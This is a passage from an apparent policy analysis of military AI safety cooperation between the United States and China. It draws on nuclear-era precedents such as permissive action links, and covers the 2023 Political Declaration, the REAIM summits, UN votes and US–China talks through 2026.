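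Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet SS-20, which the treaty banned, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, but inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Both governments could trust this physical measurement, but no comparable test exists for what a neural network was going to do. Leys has simpler doubts about black boxes. Even an accurate report may be too late if fighting has already started, and lessons from one pair of systems may not apply to the next.

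Compensation can work without this evidence, since the two sides need not agree about intention or even fault. In 1996 the United States agreed, without accepting legal liability, to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner. The agreement came eight years after the shooting, much too late to ease tensions at the time. The amount also matters. After the Hainan collision, China asked for about $1 million and refused a US offer of $34,567.

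## Whether safety methods can be shared with a rival

If a fault in Chinese weapons could hurt Americans, and American engineers knew how to prevent it, the United States would have a selfish reason to tell China how. Danzig reached much the same conclusion in 2018. But a method that makes a weapon safer may also make it more effective, and sharing the method may reveal secrets about the weapons of the country that shares it. Rivals have faced this choice longest with nuclear weapons.

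### Why the United States helped some rivals and not others

A nuclear state should want its rivals' weapons to be safe from accidents and theft. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, asks why the United States has nevertheless shared safety technology with some rivals and withheld it from others.

Ding's explanation is that some technologies are simple enough to describe on paper, while complex ones depend on know-how that engineers acquire by working closely together. To share a complex technology, engineers from both countries have to meet often and speak frankly about their weapons, which nuclear secrecy prevents. A government can therefore want its rival's arsenal to be safer and still be unable to help.

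In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Both governments saw the benefit, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how American warheads worked. Washington did not share the designs with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes the difference partly to American experts' earlier contact with their Soviet counterparts, since they had few such relationships in the other two countries. American policymakers also feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. The New York Times reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected an American lock might hide a switch for disabling their warheads.

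### How a permissive action link works

Before the locks existed, American inspectors visited a German airfield where a German pilot sat in an aircraft loaded with ready-to-use American nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the aircraft took off without permission. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told the sentry to shoot the bomb instead.

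A permissive action link blocks a weapon's arming system until someone enters a code. According to a history of the locks on a Columbia University website, the earliest were three-digit combination locks. Electromechanical switches with four-digit codes followed, and later models took six digits and then 12. Because a thief with enough time could try all 10,000 four-digit codes, engineers made later locks disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Some locks accept several codes, so one transmission can unlock a particular group of weapons.

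A thief might also ignore the code and wire around the lock. This was fairly easy with the first models, which engineers attached to the weapon's circuitry. They later buried the lock deep inside the weapon and added a protective skin. Anyone who cuts through the skin ruins the weapon, which must then go back to the factory.

The principle of a warhead lock is simple enough to share without the design. Nobody can arm the weapon without a code, and tampering disables it. A Soviet engineer who knew this could build a lock for a Soviet warhead without learning anything about American ones. But an engineer who wanted help burying the lock inside a warhead would have to discuss the wiring around it.

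Permissive action links guard against unauthorized use, and other devices guard against accidents. When an American B-52 bomber crashed in North Carolina in 1961, all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its bombs failed. Modern American warheads isolate the firing circuit behind switches that close only after a distinctive signal, which fire or impact is very unlikely to imitate. The government usually leaves this signal unclassified because it isn't meant to stop a thief. "One-point safety" means that a warhead produces almost no nuclear blast if the explosives around its core go off at a single point by accident. It is much harder to share because it depends on the warhead's shape and materials.

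### China asks for a lock

In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. Siegfried Hecker, who also directed Los Alamos, from 1986 to 1997, describes the visit and what followed in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links, and Agnew took the request to Washington. Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

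The officials' legal reasoning was doubtful. The treaty bars nuclear states from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts China, which tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear state. The technology's complexity doesn't fully explain the refusal either. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, so Washington could have described to China a simple device that the United States itself still relied on.

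China probably needed help with weapon safety. In 1994 Hecker's team concluded that China relied on strict procedures for safety, and that its warheads seemed to lack one-point safety and explosives that resist accidental detonation. The team also thought Russia might already have helped China with weapon locks. Chinese scientists said they were keen to work with the Americans on weapon safety. Hecker hoped to start with basic science and move on to sensitive subjects like this once the two sides trusted each other. Instead, the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping track of nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised it.

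By then Los Alamos had been receiving Chinese scientists for 16 years, so a lack of contact is a weaker explanation for this decision than for the one in 1982. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

The worry about spying had some basis. In 1999 a congressional committee's Cox Report accused China of stealing the designs of advanced American warheads. A panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel also asked the government to consider how contacts between laboratories could improve safety and the command and control of weapons. Congress ignored that advice, and China cut off its weapons scientists' contact with the American laboratories. China later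 offered to resume contact if Washington would write that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial, but Bush administration officials would agree only to call it legal.

Hecker rejects the view that China built its arsenal mainly through theft, but his account also supports scepticism about sharing safety methods. He writes that Chinese scientists were more interested in how Americans organised weapons research than in particular secrets, and that China later rebuilt its weapons laboratories on the American model. If Ding is right that sharing complex safety methods requires close working relationships, a rival can also use those relationships to learn how to run a better weapons laboratory.

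China's last nuclear tests also helped improve both safety and performance. Chinese scientists told Hecker in 1994 that they needed a few more tests to make their weapons safer. The tests they carried out by 1996 helped them design safer, lighter and smaller warheads.

### AI methods that resemble the lock

An AI safety method resembles an early permissive action link if it restricts a weapon without making it more accurate, an engineer can describe it without revealing a particular system, and the other country can build its own version. For example, a missile battery might need an officer's code before it could fire at an aircraft with a crew. A drone might disarm itself after a set time or outside a set area. American engineers could explain either idea to Chinese engineers without showing them any software.

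An update could also remove a software lock. Even a good lock helps only if its owner wants it to work. The Columbia history reports that the Pentagon once set the unlock code at its missile silos to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this.

Other methods are more like one-point safety because they depend on the details of the system. Suppose American engineers had taught a drone's recognition software to tell a fishing boat from a missile boat in fog. To pass on the method, they might have to share training images and examples of the software's mistakes. The images would help Chinese drones find missile boats, and the mistakes would show China how to fool American drones.

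The comparison with nuclear locks is limited because a permissive action link only stops people from using a weapon without permission, and many AI accidents would involve weapons that an authorised person had switched on. If the press accounts of the Minab school strike are right, the people using the software had permission, so a code would not have stopped them. The easiest methods to share may therefore do little to prevent strikes on mistaken targets.

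Locks on nuclear weapons can also encourage riskier behaviour. The American military resisted these locks, called permissive action links, for years, then accepted them because they let it spread the weapons around in a crisis without losing control of them. RAND applies the same reasoning to AI, warning that "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. Stafford and colleagues found this effect, known as risk compensation, in their model of technology races.

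Suppose, in the earlier game, that an accident would mean a loss of 100 for each side and that China will rush its drones into service whatever the United States does. Sharing a method that cut the chance of an accident from 5% to 2% would reduce the United States' expected loss by 3. If the method also improved China's drones enough to reduce the US advantage by 2, the United States would still gain 1 by sharing it. But if China had been testing its drones fully, and the method made it confident enough to rush them, the United States would face a new 2% chance of an accident and would also fall behind.

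### What each kind of method gives away

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of civilian AI research. They ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or let the rival do harm, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They judge cooperation on verification and common protocols less difficult than on shared infrastructure and evaluations, but do not rule out the latter two. The table applies their reasoning, and RAND's, to military AI.

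| Topic | What a rival could learn | How it could improve the rival's weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of an incident and reporting forms | Little, if each country keeps its reports at home | Very little |
| Protocols for testing and approval | Little, if they record what both sides already know | Somewhat, by making weapons more reliable |
| Ways to verify a claim about a system | Details of chips or data-centre security | Little, unless the check reveals new properties |
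| Shared software and computing power | Details of national infrastructure | Substantially, if the rival uses them for other research |
| Tests of a model's dangerous abilities | How to draw out a model's best performance | Substantially, because the tests can guide training |
| Methods for training or understanding models | Technical insights that apply to many systems | Potentially the most |

Sharing work on the harder topics reveals more, because methods for testing a model can also be used to improve it. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers try to get its best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' performance on many tasks, and developers then built it into some systems. RAND points out that a test of a model's hacking skills could also help someone train it to hack.

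Training methods have the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. RAND notes that the method works as well for Communist Party ideology as for American values. Research into how models work internally is meant to show whether they are safe, but it has also inspired more efficient designs. These would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips.

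Verification is easier to share because it can be limited to claims that both sides already know about. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with approved sensors of a set resolution. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's nuclear test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. A rival might still plant a flaw in a verification tool to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find faults in them.

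Sharing protocols carries less technical risk but more political risk, since governments and companies often use international standards to favour their own industries. A protocol that adds little to what both countries already know reveals less, but they also learn less from it.

RAND prefers cooperation on risk-management protocols and incident reporting to technical help. It also supports discussing "red lines", meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for greater concern, and the experience of running a safety institute. The United States might also learn from China, whose three AI regulations in force in January 2025 all required some form of incident reporting. RAND concedes that Chinese researchers will probably discover most American safety methods on their own, but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up.

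That advice is sensible for civilian AI, but shared definitions and reports would mostly help after a military accident. The methods that prevent a weapon from choosing the wrong target are mostly near the bottom of the table. For these, the United States may be able to safely offer only a general warning, such as telling China that a certain kind of recognition software fails in fog, and leave Chinese engineers to find the remedy.

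### What cooperation on nuclear security achieved

After the Cox Report, American laboratories could still work with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. In 2011 they agreed to build a Center of Excellence for nuclear security near Beijing, and it opened in 2016. Hecker thinks this cooperation greatly improved security throughout China's nuclear complex, but he concedes that the Americans cannot be sure how much of the improvement reached the weapons sites, because they lost direct contact with those sites.

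From 2014 Stanford University ran a programme with Chinese experts, including people from the institute that designs China's warheads. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe how the programme avoided passing on technology. China could already build whatever security equipment it wanted, so the two sides discussed threats and what a defence must do, and each country designed its own equipment. Everyone could work on the same model of a danger even if they disagreed about the numbers in it.

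The programme held six workshops in Beijing between 2014 and 2019. The early ones covered smuggled nuclear material, "dirty bombs" that scatter radioactive material, and how to trace such material to its source. In one exercise, young specialists from both countries invented attacks on a fictional city, and in the next they compared ways of detecting the radioactive material before it got there. The last two workshops covered North Korea's nuclear programme and how inspectors might confirm that the country had disarmed.

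Brandt and Hecker list better exchange of information, new methods of joint analysis and stronger relationships among the achievements. They point out that Chinese colleagues found new bureaucratic ways to keep the work going when politics seemed to block it. They admit that success in such programmes is hard to measure, and their evidence is mostly of attendance and goodwill. They do not show that the workshops led either government to change how it protected nuclear material. A 2020 review of similar dialogues by Brad Roberts, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that they improved understanding but did not produce lasting changes in policy.

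The COVID-19 pandemic halted the Stanford programme in early 2020, and official cooperation has worsened since. Hecker (2026) calls military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent" and says a recent congressional report on the Department of Energy's research ties with China sounds alarmingly like the Cox Report.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, says that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026), but experts still meet. On 28 and 29 July 2026, NTI held a Track II dialogue with two Chinese organisations at the Center of Excellence. Participants discussed using AI to manage data and detect intruders at nuclear sites, the security of new kinds of reactor, and rules against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities. Simon Thorpe of NTI writes that the dialogue shows there is still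 plenty to agree on.

The subjects they chose help explain why. Software that detects intruders at a Chinese reactor protects China from thieves and the United States from what the thieves might do with the material, without making Chinese missiles more accurate. Few military AI systems help both countries in this way, because most are meant for use against the other country.

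## The 2023 Political Declaration and other attempts at shared rules

A government unwilling to share its safety methods with a rival can still publish the principles behind them and invite every country to adopt those principles. The United States tried this with the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented it on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised.

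Much of the declaration's text came from principles that the Pentagon and NATO had already adopted. Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, told the summit that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed", according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Washington wanted other militaries to be careful with AI but did not propose that anyone give it up.

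No other country publicly signed the United States' February 2023 declaration, according to CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024). The United States released a revised version that November, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed it. The total reached 47 within weeks, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, and had passed 50 by March 2024. More than half of the endorsers were European, and others included Japan, Australia, Singapore and Libya. China has not endorsed either version.

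### What endorsing states promise

The February version had twelve provisions, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists in full. The November version has ten measures, lettered A to J.

| | What a state should do | Main change since February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Make its armed forces adopt and follow these principles | States no longer have to publish principles of their own |
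| B | Check that it uses military AI lawfully, for example through legal reviews | States should also consider using AI to protect civilians |
| C | Have senior officials oversee systems whose failure or misuse could do great harm | The word "all" before such systems is gone |
| D | Reduce unintended bias | Almost none |
| E | Make sure staff take appropriate care | The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is gone |
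| F | Keep data, methods and designs open to audit | Only the state's own defence staff need to be able to audit them |
| G | Train the people who use AI or approve its use to understand its limits | Training should also reduce automation bias |
| H | Give each system a clearly defined use and design it for that use | None |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Almost none |
| J | Guard against failures, for example by being able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off | Switching off is now an example instead of a design requirement |

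The declaration is not legally binding. Endorsers promise to carry out the measures, announce their commitment, release "appropriate information" about what they have done and keep meeting. UN Web TV's summary of a UN side event, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, mentions expert exchanges and training for less experienced states. No outsider checks compliance, and six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", so each state decides how much care is enough.

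Measures I and J deal most directly with accidents. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain how the drafters, who included Steene, a Pentagon adviser, meant them to work. Testing should be stricter where a failure would do more harm, and engineers should keep monitoring a system that keeps learning in service, in case it loses a safety feature it had when it passed its tests. They cite software that destroys off-course space rockets as an example of a safeguard, because it reacts much faster than a person could.

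Two other measures help less directly. Under measure G, operators should learn to avoid the mistake Patriot crews made in 2003, when they agreed with a machine by reflex. Under measure H, a military should decide what a system is for before building it. Steene and Jenks think a vaguely defined system is more likely to do something nobody intended.

The weaker wording on switching systems off is partly reasonable, because the declaration covers all military AI, including payroll software, for which a rule written for missiles would make little sense. But the weaker wording also lets a state field a weapon that nobody can recall, such as the robot submarine in Leys's scenario that sinks a Chinese cruiser after the ceasefire.

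All ten measures concern what a state does inside its own armed forces. They could make accidents rarer, but they do not require a government to tell another country when one of its systems has failed, or why. Steene and Jenks say that the audits under measure F are not meant for outsiders. Even if China had signed the declaration, it would not help a Chinese admiral work out whether a drone had fired by mistake.

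### The nuclear clause that disappeared

The largest change between the February and November versions was the removal of a provision that states keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated this provision as a central proposal of the declaration.

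CNAS urged Washington to keep pushing for a consensus on nuclear weapons, which suggests that the drafters had been unable to get one. Endorsements rose from none to 32 after the United States dropped the nuclear clause, but the clause may not have been what kept countries away, because the Americans had also softened other passages and spent nine months looking for supporters.

Dropping the clause did not change American policy. Britain, France and the United States had made the same promise in almost the same words in 2022. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that Congress, in the defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year, declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decisions on nuclear weapons. It also quotes the November 2024 statement by Biden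 and Xi, which covers only "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The promise Biden and Xi made is much narrower than the February 2023 wording, which also covered "informing" a decision. Informing includes detecting missiles and judging whether an alarm is real, which was Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983. A government could replace everyone in Petrov's position with software and still keep the promise, so long as a person gave the final order. The promise therefore doesn't address Qi's fear that a leader might keep full control of the launch order but base it on flawed analysis.

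### From The Hague to A Coruña

The summit where the United States presented its declaration also produced a separate "call to action" from the hosts. Fifty-seven governments joined it, including the United States and China. Russia was not invited, and Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not join. The signatories committed themselves to very little. They promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to write national strategies for military AI.

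At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". It was also non-binding, but it was more specific and included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not, as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported. Two months later, Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so opposition to that principle was probably not why China declined to sign in Seoul.

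The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its text, "Pathways to Action", contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, rigorous testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed at the time, and both the United States and China declined, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments were caught in a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared accepting tighter limits than their adversaries.

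More countries signed later. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 signatories, nearly two-thirds of them European. Three of the signatories, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, describes A Coruña as the first REAIM summit whose outcome neither Washington nor Beijing supported. It was unclear in February whether there would be a fourth summit.

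Reuters reported, in an article carried by Dawn, that China had stayed out of the earlier texts as well. According to the American Journal of International Law's more detailed account of The Hague, every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia signed. By that account, China signed the Hague text, which was the vaguest, but none of the later ones.

### The votes at the United Nations

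UN General Assembly resolutions are not binding either, but governments have to vote on them in public. The first resolution on military AI reached the Assembly's disarmament committee in November 2024. Its sponsors warned of an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* records that the committee approved it by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against. The United States voted in favour.

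On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted on a second resolution with the same title and a new one about AI in nuclear command and control.

| | Military AI | AI in nuclear command and control |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 167 | 118 |
| Against | 5 | 9 |
| Abstaining | 5 | 44 |
| United States | Against | Against |
| China | Neither against nor abstaining | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against |

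The United States, Russia, Burundi, Israel and North Korea voted against the military AI resolution, according to the United Nations record. China is not listed among the opponents or abstainers, so it almost certainly voted in favour.

The resolution mainly arranged for states to meet informally in Geneva and exchange views. American diplomats nevertheless said the United States would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that they feared the resolution was a first step towards a global regime with centralised control over the technology. The meeting, the first of its kind under UN auspices, went ahead on 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

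The vote on nuclear weapons is harder to interpret. In the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), states demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against it, though they had promised much the same thing for years. China, which had affirmed human control with Biden a year earlier, abstained, as did India and Pakistan.

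Part of the explanation may be that the resolution opens by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons can guarantee against their use, which the nuclear powers have little wish to endorse. It also covers whole command systems, which involve far more than the decision to launch. RSIS still values the resolution as a platform for discussing how much human oversight such systems need. On 4 December 2026 the 75 countries that have committed themselves to abolishing nuclear weapons, none of which has any, repeated the demand, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

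### Safety rules as a substitute for limits

Many governments want a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Since 2016 a UN group of experts has discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the group works by consensus, so a few states can block what a clear majority wants. The United States has preferred statements of how existing law applies to these weapons. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a binding treaty by 2026. Instead, governments agreed in November 2026 to hold more talks, after American and Russian opposition weakened the text and left open whether future rules would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

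Campaigners therefore saw the Political Declaration as a rival to the treaty they wanted. An official at Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs, called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The retired Chinese officers who spoke to Fedasiuk had likewise seen the Pentagon's principles, on which the declaration is based, as a way to avoid negotiating limits.

Official Chinese objections are more general. Li Chijiang called for countries to stop seeking absolute military advantage, a commitment that the declaration does not contain. A state can follow all ten measures and still try to build forces that China could not resist. The campaigners' criticism is a weaker explanation for China's absence, because Beijing itself has sought to ban only a narrow class of autonomous weapons.

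The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration or said publicly whether it still follows it. Its refusal to sign in A Coruña and its votes at the UN suggest that it has little interest in promoting shared rules. The Pentagon could still keep the declaration's measures on testing, because most of them came from there.

### Does safety attract rivals?

China's record is evidence against the idea that a shared fear of accidents will lead a rival to sign a text about safety. China signed in The Hague, where the text committed it to almost nothing, and apparently voted for a UN resolution that set up a meeting. It did not join the American declaration or the more detailed texts from Seoul and A Coruña, all of which dealt with safety. China may prefer to make promises about nuclear weapons directly to Washington, where it bargains as an equal, rather than join a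 list of signatories. That would explain both its refusal in Seoul and Xi's statement with Biden two months later, but Beijing has not confirmed it.

The American record is even less encouraging. The United States voted for the military AI resolution in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. Its vote changed because a new administration had a different view of who should make the rules, not because military AI had become safer.

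However, these refusals don't reliably predict what the two governments will do together. Seven months after both declined to sign in A Coruña, they agreed to set up the incident channel. A government may dislike a general code that dozens of states drafted and that critics could quote against it, but still want a phone line for a particular emergency.

There is also a good argument that a norm can matter even if a rival doesn't sign it. CNAS calls the declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus and wants more countries to join it, whether or not China does. Japan and Australia, which both operate near China, have endorsed it. If their navies test their drones more thoroughly as a result, Chinese crews will be safer too, without any promise from Beijing. This is Sheehan's parallel action with more countries taking part. It works only if endorsers change what they do, and the declaration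 gives outsiders no way to check whether they have.

A norm can also influence governments that reject the document containing it. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it has barely used them since the 1991 Gulf War. Stigma is one likely reason, though the United States also fought few wars in which it needed them. The restraint weakened when the threat seemed closer. In 2024 President Biden agreed to supply the mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty because they feared Russia.

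The rule on human control of nuclear weapons has spread in a similar way since the United States dropped it from its declaration. It now appears in the Seoul text, the Biden–Xi statement and an American law. The declaration may have contributed little to this, because Britain, France and the United States had stated the rule before the declaration existed. The rule is also easy to accept. The declaration's rules on testing would be a greater burden on a military in a hurry, and they have not yet appeared in anything Beijing has signed.

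## Talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

China has been more willing to make promises about AI to an American president than to sign texts alongside dozens of other countries. Since November 2023 the two governments have discussed AI at several summits, at a meeting of officials in Geneva and alongside trade talks in New York. They do not appear to have signed a joint text on AI at any of these meetings. Instead, each government publishes its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and the two often differ. A promise is harder to disown if it appears in both readouts.

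### Woodside and Geneva

President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023. Both governments announced afterwards that their officials would hold talks on AI. The US government said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve their safety. China listed an AI dialogue among several contacts it was willing to start or resume, including the military talks it had suspended after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Chinese scholars still treat the Woodside meeting as the origin of the official dialogue, for example in a commentary from Fudan University.

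Press reports before the summit had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of nuclear weapons control, but the presidents made no such pledge. They also left open when the talks would happen, who would attend and what they would cover, though it was easy to check whether the talks took place.

American and Chinese officials held a one-day meeting on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, led the American side with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. China sent Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, with officials from other ministries and the internet regulator. Unlike Chhabra and Center, who specialised in technology, Yang was responsible for relations with the United States as a whole.

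In its readout, Washington described a candid exchange about AI safety and said it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing said in its readout that it had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main place for making rules. Neither government announced an agreement. No second session took place before Biden left office in January 2025.

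The talks seem to have stalled because each side wanted to discuss something the other would not negotiate. Washington would not reconsider its chip export controls, and Beijing had little reason to discuss its own conduct with the government imposing them. Relations also worsened that summer, and in July 2024 China suspended separate nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. This fits the sceptics' warning that other disputes will disrupt safety talks, but a single day of talks led by diplomats is weak evidence about what engineers from the two countries could have agreed.

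### Lima and the nuclear sentence

Biden and Xi last met as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the American readout, which Lonergan quotes, the two leaders affirmed that people must keep control of "the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's readout made the same commitment in nearly the same words. Both also called in looser terms for weighing the potential risks of military AI and developing it prudently and responsibly.

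The Americans may have spent a year or more seeking this promise on nuclear weapons. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, how far China's position had moved. He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." When another reporter pointed out that China had refused to endorse the Seoul text two months earlier, Sullivan declined to explain Beijing's reasons. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the agreement followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms.

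Sullivan saw the statement as a foundation for work on AI safety and on reducing nuclear risk, by which he meant preventing mistakes and miscalculation rather than limiting the number of weapons. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" about either technology. He did not think anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He did not predict any further steps and had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would build on the statement.

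Critics reply that neither side gave up anything by making the promise. The United States had already made it with Britain and France. In October 2024, as GZERO Media notes, Biden had also issued a memorandum forbidding the use of AI to get around existing nuclear launch procedures. Sullivan's remark that there was no imminent risk supports the critics on this point, since it means the promise didn't stop anything either government was about to do.

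If the promise required so little of China, it is strange that China took so long to make it. Beijing may have objected less to the content than to discussing nuclear weapons with Washington at all. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and has long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. If that was the objection, China's concession was to agree with the American president on any statement about nuclear weapons. China has not explained its reasons, so this is a guess.

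Neither government defined "decision" or "control", and the promise does not cover the software that would warn a president of incoming missiles. The Pentagon has reported that China is building the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, as the United States already can, so both countries may depend increasingly on their warning systems.

The two presidents did not agree on a way to check this, so a government could secretly give software the power to launch while still repeating the promise.

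### Beijing, May 2026

In October 2025 Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, for the first time since Trump returned to office. They mainly discussed trade, although China named AI as a promising area for cooperation. Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. When journalists asked before the visit whether the presidents would start an official AI dialogue, a Chinese spokesperson said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for the trip. The Fudan commentary took this cautious reply as a sign that diplomats were working on the subject.

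Neither government's main account of the summit mentions AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) covers trade, Taiwan and better use of military and diplomatic channels. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers Iran, aircraft and farm exports.

The two governments announced the AI results separately. On 14 May, the day of the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep "non-state actors" from exploiting the most powerful models, Lawder reported for Reuters. Five days later, a Chinese spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in answer to a question that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue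 on AI* (2026). A dialogue commits the two sides only to meet, which is less than the agreed practices a protocol suggests, and neither official mentioned weapons.

The immediate reason for the talks was Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model that exposed serious security flaws in widely used software, rather than an accident or a military scare. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or an excuse for denying China access. They later worried that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecom networks and infrastructure remained vulnerable. This gave China a reason to support a protocol on misuse and cyberattacks and, according to Lee, crisis communication. She also expects Beijing to speed up its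 own work on AI agents, which it sees as a chance to leap ahead.

Bessent said China wanted the talks on guardrails only because the United States was ahead in AI, and that keeping that lead was of the "utmost importance". Semafor found cautious interest in Congress. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

The May agreement therefore resembles Xiao's proposal to begin with terrorists and criminals. It is weaker evidence that fear of military accidents brings rivals together. The governments had still not said which officials would meet, when or about what.

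### Washington, September 2026

Reuters reported on 21 July that officials were planning an AI dialogue for Xi's return visit to Washington. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it was afraid of falling behind, particularly after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. Bessent, by contrast, thought China wanted to talk because it was behind.

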